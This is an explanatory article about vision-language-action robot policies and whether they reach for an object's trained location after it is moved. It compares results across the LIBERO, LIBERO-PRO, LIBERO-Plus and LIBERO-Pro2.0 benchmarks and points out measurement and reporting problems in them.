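# Robot policies that reach for an object's old location after it has been moved

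## What are these robot policies, and how are they tested?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Given a picture of a table and the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", it computes the arm movements that should carry out the request. Most VLA policies start as a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, which developers then train further on recordings of robots at work. They hope the policy will keep the earlier model's ability to locate a named object in a picture, called visual grounding, and use it to find objects wherever they are.

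Tests published since 2025 have cast doubt on that hope. When researchers moved an object, many policies still reached for where it had been during training. Most of this evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, LIBERO, so how policies are trained and scored on it matters as much as how they work.

### From images to movements

The main input is an image from a camera that overlooks the scene. Many policies also take a second image from a camera on the robot's wrist, which shows the area around the gripper, and some take the state of the robot's joints and gripper. OpenVLA, an early open-source policy, takes one image and the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of π0.5 that takes both camera images and the instruction. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, also takes the robot's state.

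The policy outputs small movements called actions. In LIBERO, each action is seven numbers. Six control how the robot's hand moves and turns, and the seventh opens or closes the gripper. Early policies produced one action per image. Later ones predict a short run of actions, called an action chunk, and execute some or all of it before taking new images and predicting again, which is called replanning. The policy gets no new images while the arm executes those actions. π0.5 predicts ten actions and executes five. An episode on LIBERO's Object tasks lasts at most 280 steps, so π0.5 can replan dozens of times, using up to 56 sets of images, and could change course if it heads for the wrong place.

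### Training by imitation

These policies learn by imitation, using a method called behavioural cloning. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands at every step. Each successful recording is called a demonstration. In training, the network receives the images and instruction from a recorded step and predicts an action, and the training procedure adjusts the network to bring that prediction closer to what the person did. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines the quantity to minimise as the average, over all tasks and recorded steps, of a loss L(π(o; T), a), where o is what the robot has sensed so far, T is the task, a is the person's action and π is the policy.

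The loss compares the network's predicted movements with those in the demonstrations. It doesn't measure whether the network found the object, and a network that remembers the object's location can match the demonstrations as well as one that locates it.

VLA policies usually learn in two stages, first from a large and varied pool of robot data and then from demonstrations of the tasks they will be tested on. The second stage is called fine-tuning.

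### The models that recur

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. As *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains, OpenVLA divides the range of each number in an action into 256 equal bins and reassigns the 256 least-used entries in its language model's vocabulary to represent them. The model then predicts the next bin much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

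OpenVLA-OFT is the same network as OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe, from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025). It predicts a whole chunk of actions in parallel, as ordinary numbers instead of bins, and its training minimises the absolute difference between those numbers and the human demonstrator's actions.

The π models come from the company Physical Intelligence. *π0* (2024) joined a vision-language model to an "action expert", a part of the network that handles only actions and generates them by flow matching. Flow matching starts from a chunk of random numbers, A. The network predicts a velocity v, the direction in which A should change, and the sampler replaces A with A + δv, where δ is a small step size. In LIBERO tests, the sampler takes ten such steps to turn the noise into movement. The starting noise doesn't depend on the instruction,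 so the instruction can influence the arm only through v.

π0-FAST drops flow matching and goes back to predicting tokens one after another. It relies on a compression scheme from *FAST* (2025), which rewrites a chunk as a sum of smooth waves and then merges frequent patterns into single tokens. π0.5, the successor to π0 that *π0.5* (2025) presented, keeps flow matching and aims at "open-world generalization", that is, at settings beyond those in its training data.

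The tests also include SmolVLA, a compact model for affordable hardware; TurboVLA, a 2026 model designed for fast control on a single consumer graphics card; and UniVLA. Two separate 2025 models share the name UniVLA, one with about 7 billion parameters and one with about 8 billion.

The table gives the settings that Zhang and colleagues used for six of these policies and each policy's average success rate on LIBERO's original tasks. They measured the π0.5 score themselves and took the others from published reports. By default, SmolVLA executes all 50 of its predicted actions before it takes another image, but Zhang and colleagues cut this to ten.

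| Policy | How it produces a chunk | Actions predicted | Actions executed before replanning | Success on original LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | all numbers in parallel | 8 | 8 | 96.8% |
| TurboVLA | one pass through the network | 12 | 12 | 97.7% |
| SmolVLA | ten steps from noise | 50 | 10 | 87.3% |
| π0-FAST | one token after another | 10 | 5 | 85.5% |
| π0 | ten steps from noise | 50 | 5 | 94.2% |
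| π0.5 | ten steps from noise | 10 | 5 | 96.7% |

### LIBERO

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. LIBERO has 130 tasks for a simulated arm on tabletops and in kitchens. VLA developers use it more simply, fine-tuning on all the tasks in a suite together and testing on the same tasks. Jiang, Tan and colleagues counted 79 preprints that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone (*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, 2026).

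VLA developers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each:

- **Spatial.** Every task asks for a bowl on a plate. The scene holds two identical bowls, and only their positions tell them apart.
- **Object.** Each task asks the robot to pick up a different object and put it down in a target place.
- **Goal.** The objects and their arrangement stay the same across all ten tasks, and the thing to be done with them changes.
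- **Long** (also LIBERO-10). Each task chains two subtasks.

Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, which human experts recorded by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. Each task also has a goal, written as a logical statement that the simulator can check. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside it. The episode succeeds when both are true and fails if it reaches the step limit first. There is no partial credit, so a policy that drops the bowl just short of the drawer gets the same score as one that never touches it.

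The success rate is the share of episodes that end in success. VLA tests normally run 50 episodes per task, each from a different stored start state, which makes 500 per suite. (Liu and colleagues ran only 20 per task in their own experiments.)

Scores listed under the same model name do not always come from the same network. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four OpenVLA networks, one for each suite, but one network each for π0 and π0.5. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), a study of policies that neglect their instructions, used a single OpenVLA-OFT network trained on all four suites. Jiang and colleagues report scores for OpenVLA of 53.7% to 88.4% depending on the suite, while Zhou and colleagues report 93% to 99%. The higher scores look much more like those of OpenVLA-OFT, which Zhou and colleagues may have run instead.

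### How little a test scene differs from a training scene

Zhou and colleagues put the similarity formally. They describe a task by its instruction ℓ, its objects O, its surroundings E, its goal G and a probability distribution p₀ over starting arrangements. For LIBERO's test tasks, which they mark with a prime, they write

ℓ′ = ℓ, O′ = O, E′ = E, G′ = G, and d(p₀, p₀′) ≤ ε, with ε much smaller than 1.

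The first four equations mean that nothing about the task changes. In the last expression, d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It doesn't show how far objects move, so LIBERO's scene files are a better guide to the size of the change. In the file for the drawer task, the bowl may start anywhere in a square 0.05 units wide, and the cabinet anywhere in a square 0.02 units wide. Their starting orientations don't vary. The file doesn't specify a unit, but if it is the metre, as is usual in physics simulators, the bowl's starting point varies by at most five centimetres along each axis.

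Jiang and colleagues tested whether success depends on the particular stored start states. They drew new ones from the same generator and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies. Success rates changed by −0.62, +0.30 and −0.14 percentage points, which is within the noise. The policies had evidently not just fitted the stored list, but the generator hardly ever produces a scene unlike those they were trained on.

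The same group also built a deliberately weak policy for LIBERO. It has 90 million parameters and receives a task number instead of a written instruction. It scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100.0% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the policy separately for each suite and kept the best of several versions. The experiment shows that LIBERO can be solved without reading instructions, but the policy still receives camera images, so it doesn't show how much the tasks depend on vision. Jiang and colleagues also note that a policy with a high LIBERO score may well have the broader skill, but the score is not evidence of it.

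### Two policies with the same score

In the Object task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", one policy might find the bottle in the image and steer towards it. Another might have learned only that this instruction goes with a certain spot on the table. It would move the arm there, correct slightly at the end for the few centimetres of jitter, close the gripper and carry whatever it holds to the basket.

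Both policies can succeed in 50 out of 50 episodes on the standard test. The second has little to remember, because the target object in the Object suite is always in one of two fixed places, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the bottle trades places with a carton elsewhere on the table and the instruction stays the same, the first policy still picks up the bottle. The second grasps the carton and may put it smoothly in the basket, which scores zero because it is the wrong object. Real policies may fall between these extremes, but when Zhou and colleagues included relocations of this kind in LIBERO-PRO, success rates above 90% fell to zero or nearly zero on many tasks.

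### Where the arm went

A success rate of zero does not by itself show that the arm returned to the old location. The policy may have reached the moved bottle and failed to grip it, gripped it and missed the basket, or run out of time.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded the first close, the first step in an episode at which the gripper command changes from open to closed. They assigned it to the nearest object or fixture, and Reach is the share of episodes in which that was the target object. For tasks that involve no grasping, such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate, they used the first contact instead.

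SmolVLA had the same success rate on two test suites but failed differently on each. Zhang and colleagues ran it under LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation, which relocates objects and keeps the instruction the same. Its success rate was 0.0% on both the Object and Spatial suites, but its Reach was 0.0% on Object and 88.8% on Spatial. When the gripper first closed, it was never on the target object in the Object suite, but it usually was in the Spatial suite, where the policy failed later in the task.

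A policy's success rate can also be higher than its Reach, because the simulator checks only the end result and the policy may recover from a bad first grab. On the Object suite, π0 had a Reach of 0.0% and a success rate of 0.2% (one episode in 500).

The nearest object gets the credit even when the gripper closes on empty air, but this seldom matters in practice. Across 30,147 reaches, the gripper typically closed about two centimetres from the centre of the credited object, and in only 71 cases was it more than 15 centimetres away. A low Reach is harder to interpret, because the gripper may have closed at the training location, on some third object or over bare table. In their comparison of six policies, Zhang and colleagues also logged where the gripper closed whenever its first close missed the target.

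## What happened in LIBERO-PRO when objects were moved, replaced or removed?

LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark Zhou and colleagues released in October 2025, keeps LIBERO's scoring and changes only the conditions the policy faces. They published no measure like Reach and relied on a few illustrated episodes to show where the arm went.

### Five changes to a task

LIBERO-PRO alters one part of a LIBERO task. Zhou and colleagues sort the alterations into four groups: objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The instruction group contains two distinct tests, one that rephrases the request and one that asks for something different, so there are five perturbations in practice.

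*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides the changes more usefully, by whether the movement from the demonstrations would still complete the altered task. It usually would if someone repainted the bottle, but it wouldn't if someone moved the bottle.

| Perturbation | What changes | Does the demonstrated movement still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Object | colour, texture or size of an object | usually |
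| Semantic | wording of the instruction | yes |
| Environment | background, lighting and other surroundings | yes |
| Position | where the objects stand | no |
| Task | the object or action requested | no |

Only Position and Task can expose a policy that has memorised where to go. A policy that always sends its arm to the same spot for the same request can still do well on the other three, and Zhou and colleagues call much of that apparent robustness illusory.

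They put two limits on every perturbation:

dist_k(x, x⁽ᵏ⁾) ≤ δ_k and d(T, T⁽ᵏ⁾) > ε.

Here x is the part of the task that changes, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is its new version, and δ_k limits the size of the change for perturbation type k, so that the altered task stays coherent and physically possible. T is the original task, T⁽ᵏ⁾ is the altered one, and d is again the total variation distance. LIBERO's test tasks stay within ε of the training tasks, while LIBERO-PRO's must be more than ε away. Zhou and colleagues give no values for δ_k or ε, so the formulas describe the intended limits but not how far a bottle is moved.

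The LIBERO-PRO paper also gives little detail about where objects go under the Position perturbation, mentioning only alternative regions of the scene and a layout that must remain physically possible. Chen and colleagues report that in the benchmark's files, objects or their destinations trade places. The old location therefore holds another object, as in the earlier example of the bottle and the carton.

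### Success when objects traded places

Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for the usual 50 episodes on each task. All three had scored above 90% on the original tasks. The table gives their success rates under the Position perturbation. It also gives π0.5's success rates in a rerun by Chen and colleagues, with and without the perturbation.

| Policy and test | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
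|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Position (Zhou and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0, Position (Zhou and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5, Position (Zhou and colleagues) | 20% | 17% | 38% | 8% |
| π0.5, Position (Chen and colleagues) | 46.6% | 18.2% | 34.2% | 9.4% |
| π0.5, original tasks (Chen and colleagues) | 98.4% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 91.8% |

π0's average Object score is printed as 0.00, but its ten scores average 2% because it succeeded in 10% of episodes on two tasks. This small error doesn't materially change the results.

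π0.5 did better, but its averages are misleading. It solved some of the relocated tasks in nearly every episode and others in almost none, so a Goal score of 38% doesn't mean that it finds a moved object about four times in ten. It handles certain relocations and fails at others. Distance may be the reason, since success falls as an object moves further from its training location. It could also be that trading two objects disturbs some tasks more than others. Zhou and colleagues don't say how far each target travelled, so their results can't separate these explanations.

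The split also limits how much a suite average can show. Each average is closer to a sample of ten tasks than to a sample of 500 episodes, and a single task that goes from always failing to always succeeding raises it by ten percentage points.

### A replaced bottle, a missing bottle and a nonsense instruction

The illustrated episodes are all variations on one task, picking up the salad dressing and placing it in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm went to the bottle's usual spot and closed on nothing, which they call "grasping the air". When they left the bottle in place but replaced the instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx", the arm picked up the bottle along nearly the same path as before.

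These are single rollouts. Zhou and colleagues don't name the model or say how often it behaved this way.

The missing bottle is the most telling of these episodes because the image contained no bottle to guide the policy, so the location must have come from training. But it doesn't show what the policy would do if the bottle were visible somewhere else. The policy has to output a movement at every step, it learned only from successful demonstrations, and nobody taught it to refuse. Even a policy that could locate objects well might fall back on a familiar movement when the object it needs isn't there. The alphabet soup episode has the same weakness, since the scene contained no correct object to choose.

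The nonsense instruction is even weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that outside the Goal suite, the layout of the scene usually identifies the task, so a policy can ignore the instruction without doing worse. On Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, they found that altered instructions often made π0.5 perform a different task from its training, which would not happen if the policy ignored language.

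Zhou and colleagues concluded from the episodes with moved objects that the policy does no online localisation, meaning that it never determines during the episode where the object is. They also wrote that even small offsets send the arm to the memorised location. Their own measurements seem to conflict with this second claim, because OpenVLA and π0 still succeeded in some episodes until the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 until roughly 0.4.

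Chen and colleagues tested the claim more directly, using the official π0.5 network on Object tasks. An annotator watched each episode and labelled what the arm did.

- They shifted the target by 10 cm and left everything else alone. The arm followed it in 25 of 30 episodes.
- They exchanged the target with another object. The arm kept to its original behaviour in 25 of 30 episodes.
- They exchanged the two objects and then shifted the one now standing at the target's old location by 10 cm. In all nine episodes the arm tracked the shifted object and picked it up, although the instruction named the other one.

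So π0.5 uses the images to correct its aim, but after a swap it aims at whatever stands near the training location instead of the object that the instruction names. This rules out the simplest explanation of the failure, in which the arm replays stored coordinates, at least for this model.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the successor to LIBERO-PRO by some of the same researchers, draws a more cautious conclusion. It illustrates the same failures with a different task, but adds that such observations "do not by themselves establish memorization".

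### How reliable the benchmark is

There are several problems with the 2025 results, and they affect the five perturbations unequally.

Each task has a scene file that lists the objects, their starting places, the goal and the instruction. For the Semantic and Task perturbations, LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction into that file. Chen and colleagues found that the released evaluation code instead took the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. In a Task episode, the policy might therefore receive "pick up the salad dressing" while the simulator checked whether some other object had reached the basket, so a policy that did exactly as told would score zero. In a Semantic episode, the policy would receive the wording from training instead of the paraphrase.

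LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault, and Chen and colleagues followed their recommended fix. With the correct instructions, π0.5 scored 53.0% on Spatial, 11.0% on Object, 21.2% on Goal and 17.0% on Long under the Task perturbation. To check that the corrected Object tasks were possible, Chen and colleagues wrote a script that read the target's name from the instruction and was given the true position of every object. It succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes, so impossible tasks don't explain π0.5's low score on Object.

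If the 2025 scores came from the faulty loader, we can learn very little from LIBERO-PRO's Task and Semantic results. This fault doesn't affect the Position results, because the Position perturbation keeps the original instruction.

Zhou and colleagues may have run OpenVLA-OFT under the name OpenVLA, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* strengthens that suspicion. On its eight test tasks, OpenVLA scored 64.6% and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1% when nothing had changed. LIBERO-Plus, another stress test built on LIBERO, also reports far lower original scores for OpenVLA than Zhou and colleagues do. The zeros under the Position perturbation would still be valid, but they may be OpenVLA-OFT's scores rather than OpenVLA's.

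π0 has a similar discrepancy. It scored above 90% on the original tasks in 2025 and 63.8% in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. The eight tasks might happen to be hard for π0, but it is more likely that the two tests used differently trained versions.

Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both report running an official π0.5 network. Their Position results agree to within four points on Object, Goal and Long, about what chance would produce in 500 episodes. On Spatial they differ by nearly 27 points, which chance can't explain. The scoring rules can't explain it either, because Chen and colleagues reported the higher score under the stricter rule. They check the goal at the end of the episode, while Zhou and colleagues count a success if the goal holds at any step. Because results cluster by task, a gap of this size could come from three tasks flipping from failure to success, which a revised scene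 file or a different version of the simulator could cause.

Fine-tuning also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and kept its language model fixed, it scored 38.3% on Object under the Position perturbation, about double the official network's 18.2%. A version they adapted to the Object suite alone, by training only a small set of added parameters, scored 0.0% under the same perturbation and 94.2% on the original tasks. Scores for π0.5 on the perturbed suite therefore ranged from zero to nearly 40%, with no change to the architecture and no new demonstrations.

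The public release lacks the altered scenery for the Environment perturbation, so Chen and colleagues could not run it. The averages contain another error. For OpenVLA on Long under the Object perturbation, the ten task scores average 0.91, but the printed figure is 0.81.

Even so, the policies still fail under the Position perturbation. Chen and colleagues reproduced a large drop on every suite with their own code. They found that GR00T-N1.7, a VLA policy that the original test did not include, never exceeded a 2.2% success rate. Most of the scenes are solvable, since a version of π0.5 that they trained on extra demonstrations with rearranged scenes succeeded in about 71% of the Object episodes.

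### Moving the object while the arm is on its way

LIBERO-PRO rearranges the scene before the episode starts, so the policy sees the new layout from the first image. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds changes during the episode. It defines 22 perturbations present at the start and 20 that occur while the robot is working, and tests 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks, two from each suite. The researchers reviewed every altered task in six rounds, with two π0.5 rollouts per round, to check that it could still be done.

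Most of the 42 perturbations, such as camera faults, delayed commands and obstacles, have little to do with object location. The main result, an average drop of 26.5 points when something changes mid-episode, is therefore weak evidence about moved objects. Three perturbations are directly relevant. One slides or turns the target before the episode starts, another swaps two objects before the start, as LIBERO-PRO does, and the third moves the target while the arm is approaching it.

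The table gives mean success across the suites. Spatial has no swap scores, so the swap column averages three suites. MolmoAct2 is a recent VLA policy. Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which use predictions of how the scene will change to help generate actions.

| Policy | Nothing changed | Target moved before start | Two objects swapped before start | Target moved during approach |
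|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 36.3% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 73.3% | 65.0% | 50.4% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 72.5% | 70.6% | 49.6% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 64.2% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 52.5% |

Cosmos Policy and MolmoAct2 differ by less than a point on the original tasks but by more than 60 points after a swap. Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA do far better when the target is displaced than after a swap, which fits the idea that another object at the old location draws the arm.

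π0.5 did much better on these swaps than on LIBERO-PRO's. On Long it scored 76.7%, against 8% and 9.4% in the two LIBERO-PRO runs. The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of this, since two tasks per suite is a small sample when results vary so much from task to task. The swaps may also be gentler, because the researchers used a safe offset wherever a direct swap was unsuitable. The scores for most policies move in steps of a sixtieth, which suggests only about 60 episodes per suite.

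Moving the target mid-approach was hard for every policy. It was hardest on the Long tasks, where the success rate fell to 5.0% for π0.5 and to zero for OpenVLA-OFT. On the Object tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 81.7% of the time. The researchers reran five policies with various changes to find out why they failed.

In one rerun, the robot stopped consulting the policy after the target moved and replayed the actions from a successful episode in which nothing had moved. For π0.5, this succeeded in 0.0% of episodes. The replay itself worked, since it succeeded in 98.8% of episodes when the only disturbance was something briefly blocking the camera's view. The 50.4% success rate that π0.5 achieved when it stayed in control must therefore have come from adjusting to the new location, which is strong evidence against the claim that such policies do no localisation during an episode. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded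 in only 5.4% of episodes, so adjustment can account for far fewer successes.

In another rerun, the researchers froze the camera images just before the target moved, for one-eighth the length of a normal episode. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 5.4% to zero. In control runs, where nothing moved, the same freeze cut its success from 97.1% to 45.6%. OpenVLA-OFT evidently depends on fresh images to carry out a familiar task, but it rarely uses them successfully to reach a target that has moved. π0.5 lost a much smaller share of its success, falling from 50.4% to 41.3% with a moved target and from 93.3% to 86.9% without. A short freeze can't show what a policy would do without any new images, since the arm may recover once they resume.

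Slow replanning could also contribute to these failures, but replanning more often barely helped OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers varied how much of each predicted chunk of actions the robot executed before taking new images, and averaged the results over five disturbances, including a moved target. Success was 21.6% when the robot executed the whole chunk, 24.1% with half and 19.2% with an eighth.

Pausing seemed to help a lot. When the robot held still after the target moved, π0.5 scored 93.8% and Cosmos Policy 98.1%. These figures are hard to take at face value because they match the scores with no disturbance, and π0.5 scored about 20 points lower when the target was in its new place from the first image. If the pause only gave the policy time to look, it shouldn't beat that lower score. The pause may have cancelled the disturbance in some way, for instance if the target was back in its usual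 place when the robot resumed.

The researchers also fine-tuned π0.5 on altered versions of eight other tasks, with ten trajectories per task, and tested it on the original eight. Its average success rate on targets moved before or during the episode rose from 61.9% to 68.8%. The same training raised success with an obstacle in the arm's path from 19.8% to 96.3%.

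## What did LIBERO-Plus find when objects were displaced?

LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects, so another object usually stands at the target's old location. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies on a benchmark that they describe as shifting only the target. Performance fell much less than on LIBERO-PRO, but still considerably.

### Seven kinds of change

Each LIBERO-Plus test changes one of seven things in a LIBERO task: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures or the image quality. Fei and colleagues started from the 40 tasks in the four suites and generated 14,000 variants, 500 for each suite and kind of change. They dropped variants that all or most of their baseline policies solved, then balanced the rest across subtypes. That left 10,030 variants,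 of which 1,525 change the layout.

LIBERO-Plus sorted the variants into five difficulty levels by counting how many of four policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) solved each one. All four solved the level-1 variants, and none solved those at level 5. The target therefore did not necessarily move furthest in the level-5 layouts.

### What the Layout tests change

The Layout dimension mixes two kinds of change. Some variants add unfamiliar objects to the scene, drawn from a set of 416, and leave the target where it was. Others randomly shift the target's starting position and orientation, along and around all three axes. The shift must preserve any relation the instruction relies on, so if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, the bowl stays next to the box.

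Fei and colleagues don't say how far they moved the targets, though they give ranges for other changes, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. The supplement to the CVPR version, *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), repeats the description of moved targets without giving a distance. Readers should be able to work out the distances from a third-party dataset, *libero eda data*, which lists numeric starting states for all 10,030 variants.

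### Success on Layout tasks

The table gives two Layout scores for each policy. The higher one appears to come from the 2,000 Layout candidates and the lower one from the 1,525 that remained after filtering. Nora is a VLA policy with 3 billion parameters, WorldVLA also learns to predict the next camera image, and RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with further training by trial and error. UniVLA is the 7-billion-parameter model of that name.

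| Policy | Original tasks | Layout, before filtering | Layout, final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 28.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 74.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 72.3% | 69.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one network for all suites | 97.6% | 73.2% | 68.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 70.3% | 68.8% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
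| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 39.4% | 38.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 31.9% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 76.5% | 74.2% |

Layout changes were among the milder changes LIBERO-Plus tested. Before filtering, they lowered the ten policies' success rates by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 62 for a new camera viewpoint and 60 for a new starting pose for the arm. The paper's headline result, a fall from 95% to below 30%, refers to the camera and starting-pose changes.

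UniVLA lost the most, 61 points, although its score on the original tasks was within two points of OpenVLA-OFT's. As in LIBERO-PRO, scores on the standard benchmark did not reveal the difference in robustness.

Results also varied by suite. On the final benchmark, π0 succeeded on 89.1% of the Spatial layouts but 44.7% of the Goal layouts, and nine of the ten policies did best on Spatial. This may be because the rule about preserving relations kept the bowls in that suite close to their usual places, but that is a guess, since the scores for each suite don't separate added objects from moved targets.

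Fei and colleagues also combined a changed layout with other changes, running OpenVLA-OFT for 2,000 trials on each combination. It succeeded in 71.8% of trials with only the layout changed, 85.8% with only the background changed and 57.0% with both. If the two changes acted independently, success with both would be about 61.5%. Success fell to 24.4% when the layout and the arm's starting pose were both changed.

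### Added objects against moved targets

When Fei and colleagues scored the two halves of Layout separately, moving the target lowered success significantly for π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, while adding objects lowered it only marginally. They concluded that current policies show "positional bias rather than genuine semantic understanding of objects".

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how badly moved targets hurt π0. Suppose UniVLA kept its 95.2% success rate when objects were added. Its Layout score was 34.3%, so scenes with added objects can have made up at most 36% of the tasks, even if it failed on every moved target. With that share, π0 must have succeeded on at least about 57% of the moved targets to reach its overall Layout score of 70.4%. The estimate hardly changes if added objects lowered UniVLA's success by a few points, but it assumes that the separate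 and overall scores come from the same tasks.

π0's success rate seems to have fallen by more than a third when the target moved, but the policy still completed most of those tasks. A policy that always went to a fixed spot couldn't have done that unless most of the shifts were tiny.

These tests don't establish the conclusion about positional bias, though it is plausible. Fei and colleagues measured whether the task succeeded and kept no statistics on where the gripper went. A policy might fail on a moved object for other reasons. The shifts include pitch and roll, so the object might start out tilted and need a different grasp. It might also be somewhere the arm seldom reached in training. They illustrate individual failures, including one where a policy mislocates a moved object, another where a policy mistakes a nearby object for the target plate, and a third where the arm hits an added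 object because it doesn't turn far enough. Only the first is relevant to displacement.

The policies' tolerance for added objects is ambiguous too. Fei and colleagues take it as a sign that the policies have learned to focus on the target, but a policy that had memorised the target's location would also ignore a new object elsewhere on the table.

### Blacking out the cameras

Fei and colleagues tested policies with blank instructions, with instructions that named a different target, and with blacked-out cameras. They blacked out the cameras to learn why changes in lighting lowered several policies' success rates by only about ten percentage points. Success fell almost to zero when every image was black. When only the overview camera was black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes by using the wrist camera.

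The near-zero result with fully black images shows that these policies depend on images even for familiar tasks. This is evidence against the idea that they simply replay a stored movement, but it isn't conclusive, because a black image is unlike anything in training and might also disrupt a memorised movement.

The wrist camera explains the tolerance for lighting changes reasonably well, because it sits close to the objects and its view changes less when the light does. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only the overview camera, lost 50 to 72 points when the lighting changed. OpenVLA-OFT lost 27 points without a wrist camera, compared with 11 for the standard version.

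The wrist-camera result is less informative about how a policy finds an object. A policy might approach the usual location from memory and use the wrist view to correct the last few centimetres, or it might locate the object in the wrist view from the start. Fei and colleagues describe no change to the objects in the black-image runs, and both methods would work with everything in its usual place. Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 corrects its aim near the training location but picks up whatever stands there, which fits the first method, at least for that policy.

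Under a new viewpoint, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. Layout success differed much less, at 77.1% with the camera and 72.3% without it. The wrist view therefore seems to help much less with changed layouts than with changed viewpoints. However, Fei and colleagues trained the version without a wrist camera separately, so the camera may not account for all of the difference between the two versions.

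### Why Layout scores are so much higher than Position scores

π0 scored 70.4% on LIBERO-Plus's Layout tasks and 0% under LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation. The gap is far too wide to come from the choice of π0 network, and three differences between the benchmarks probably contribute to it.

Part of every Layout score comes from scenes with added objects, where the target never moved. The estimate above suggests that this explains only some of π0's lead, since π0 would still succeed on at least 57% of moved targets. The mixture matters more for interpreting a rise in a Layout score. When Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes, its Layout score rose by 8.9 points, but the new data contained added objects and no moved targets.

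If LIBERO-Plus moves only the target, the old location is normally empty, whereas in LIBERO-PRO the object swapped into that location may attract the arm. Other tests suggest that this difference matters. Both π0.5 in Chen and colleagues' experiments and OpenVLA-OFT in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* coped far better with a shifted target than with a swap.

The most likely reason π0 did far better on LIBERO-Plus than in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* is that LIBERO-Plus moves objects shorter distances. Its requirement to preserve relations between objects would limit some of the shifts. An empty old location can't fully explain the difference, because π0 almost always failed in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* when the target moved and nothing replaced it, though that was a weaker version of π0.

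Of the three explanations, only the mixture of added objects and moved targets is documented for LIBERO-Plus. The other two are inferred from its description and from tests on other benchmarks, and Fei and colleagues tested neither. Measuring the shifts in the benchmark's files and rerunning the same scenes with another object at the old location could test both.

### Layout scores of newer models

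By late 2026 several policies had scored above 80% on Layout. The table lists results from three papers. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a world-action model and reports scores for many other policies. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training policies on recordings of what happens next. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates robot models with attention to cost and reproducibility.

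| Policy | Original tasks | Layout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | *ΔWAM* |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 83.9% | *ΔWAM* |
| ABot-M0 | 98.6% | 82.6% | *ΔWAM* |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 82.2% | *ΔWAM* |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 60.7% | *ΔWAM* |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 58.4% | *ΔWAM* |
| ABot-M0 with a different language model | 96.8% | 79.1% | Ma and colleagues |
| JAM (Qwen3.5-2B) | 96.6% | 84.5% | Yu and colleagues |
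| JAM (Wan) | 98.2% | 81.4% | Yu and colleagues |
| JAM (Ovis-U1) | 96.8% | 72.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| Fast-WAM | 97.0% | 67.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| ImageWAM | 92.9% | 65.0% | Yu and colleagues |

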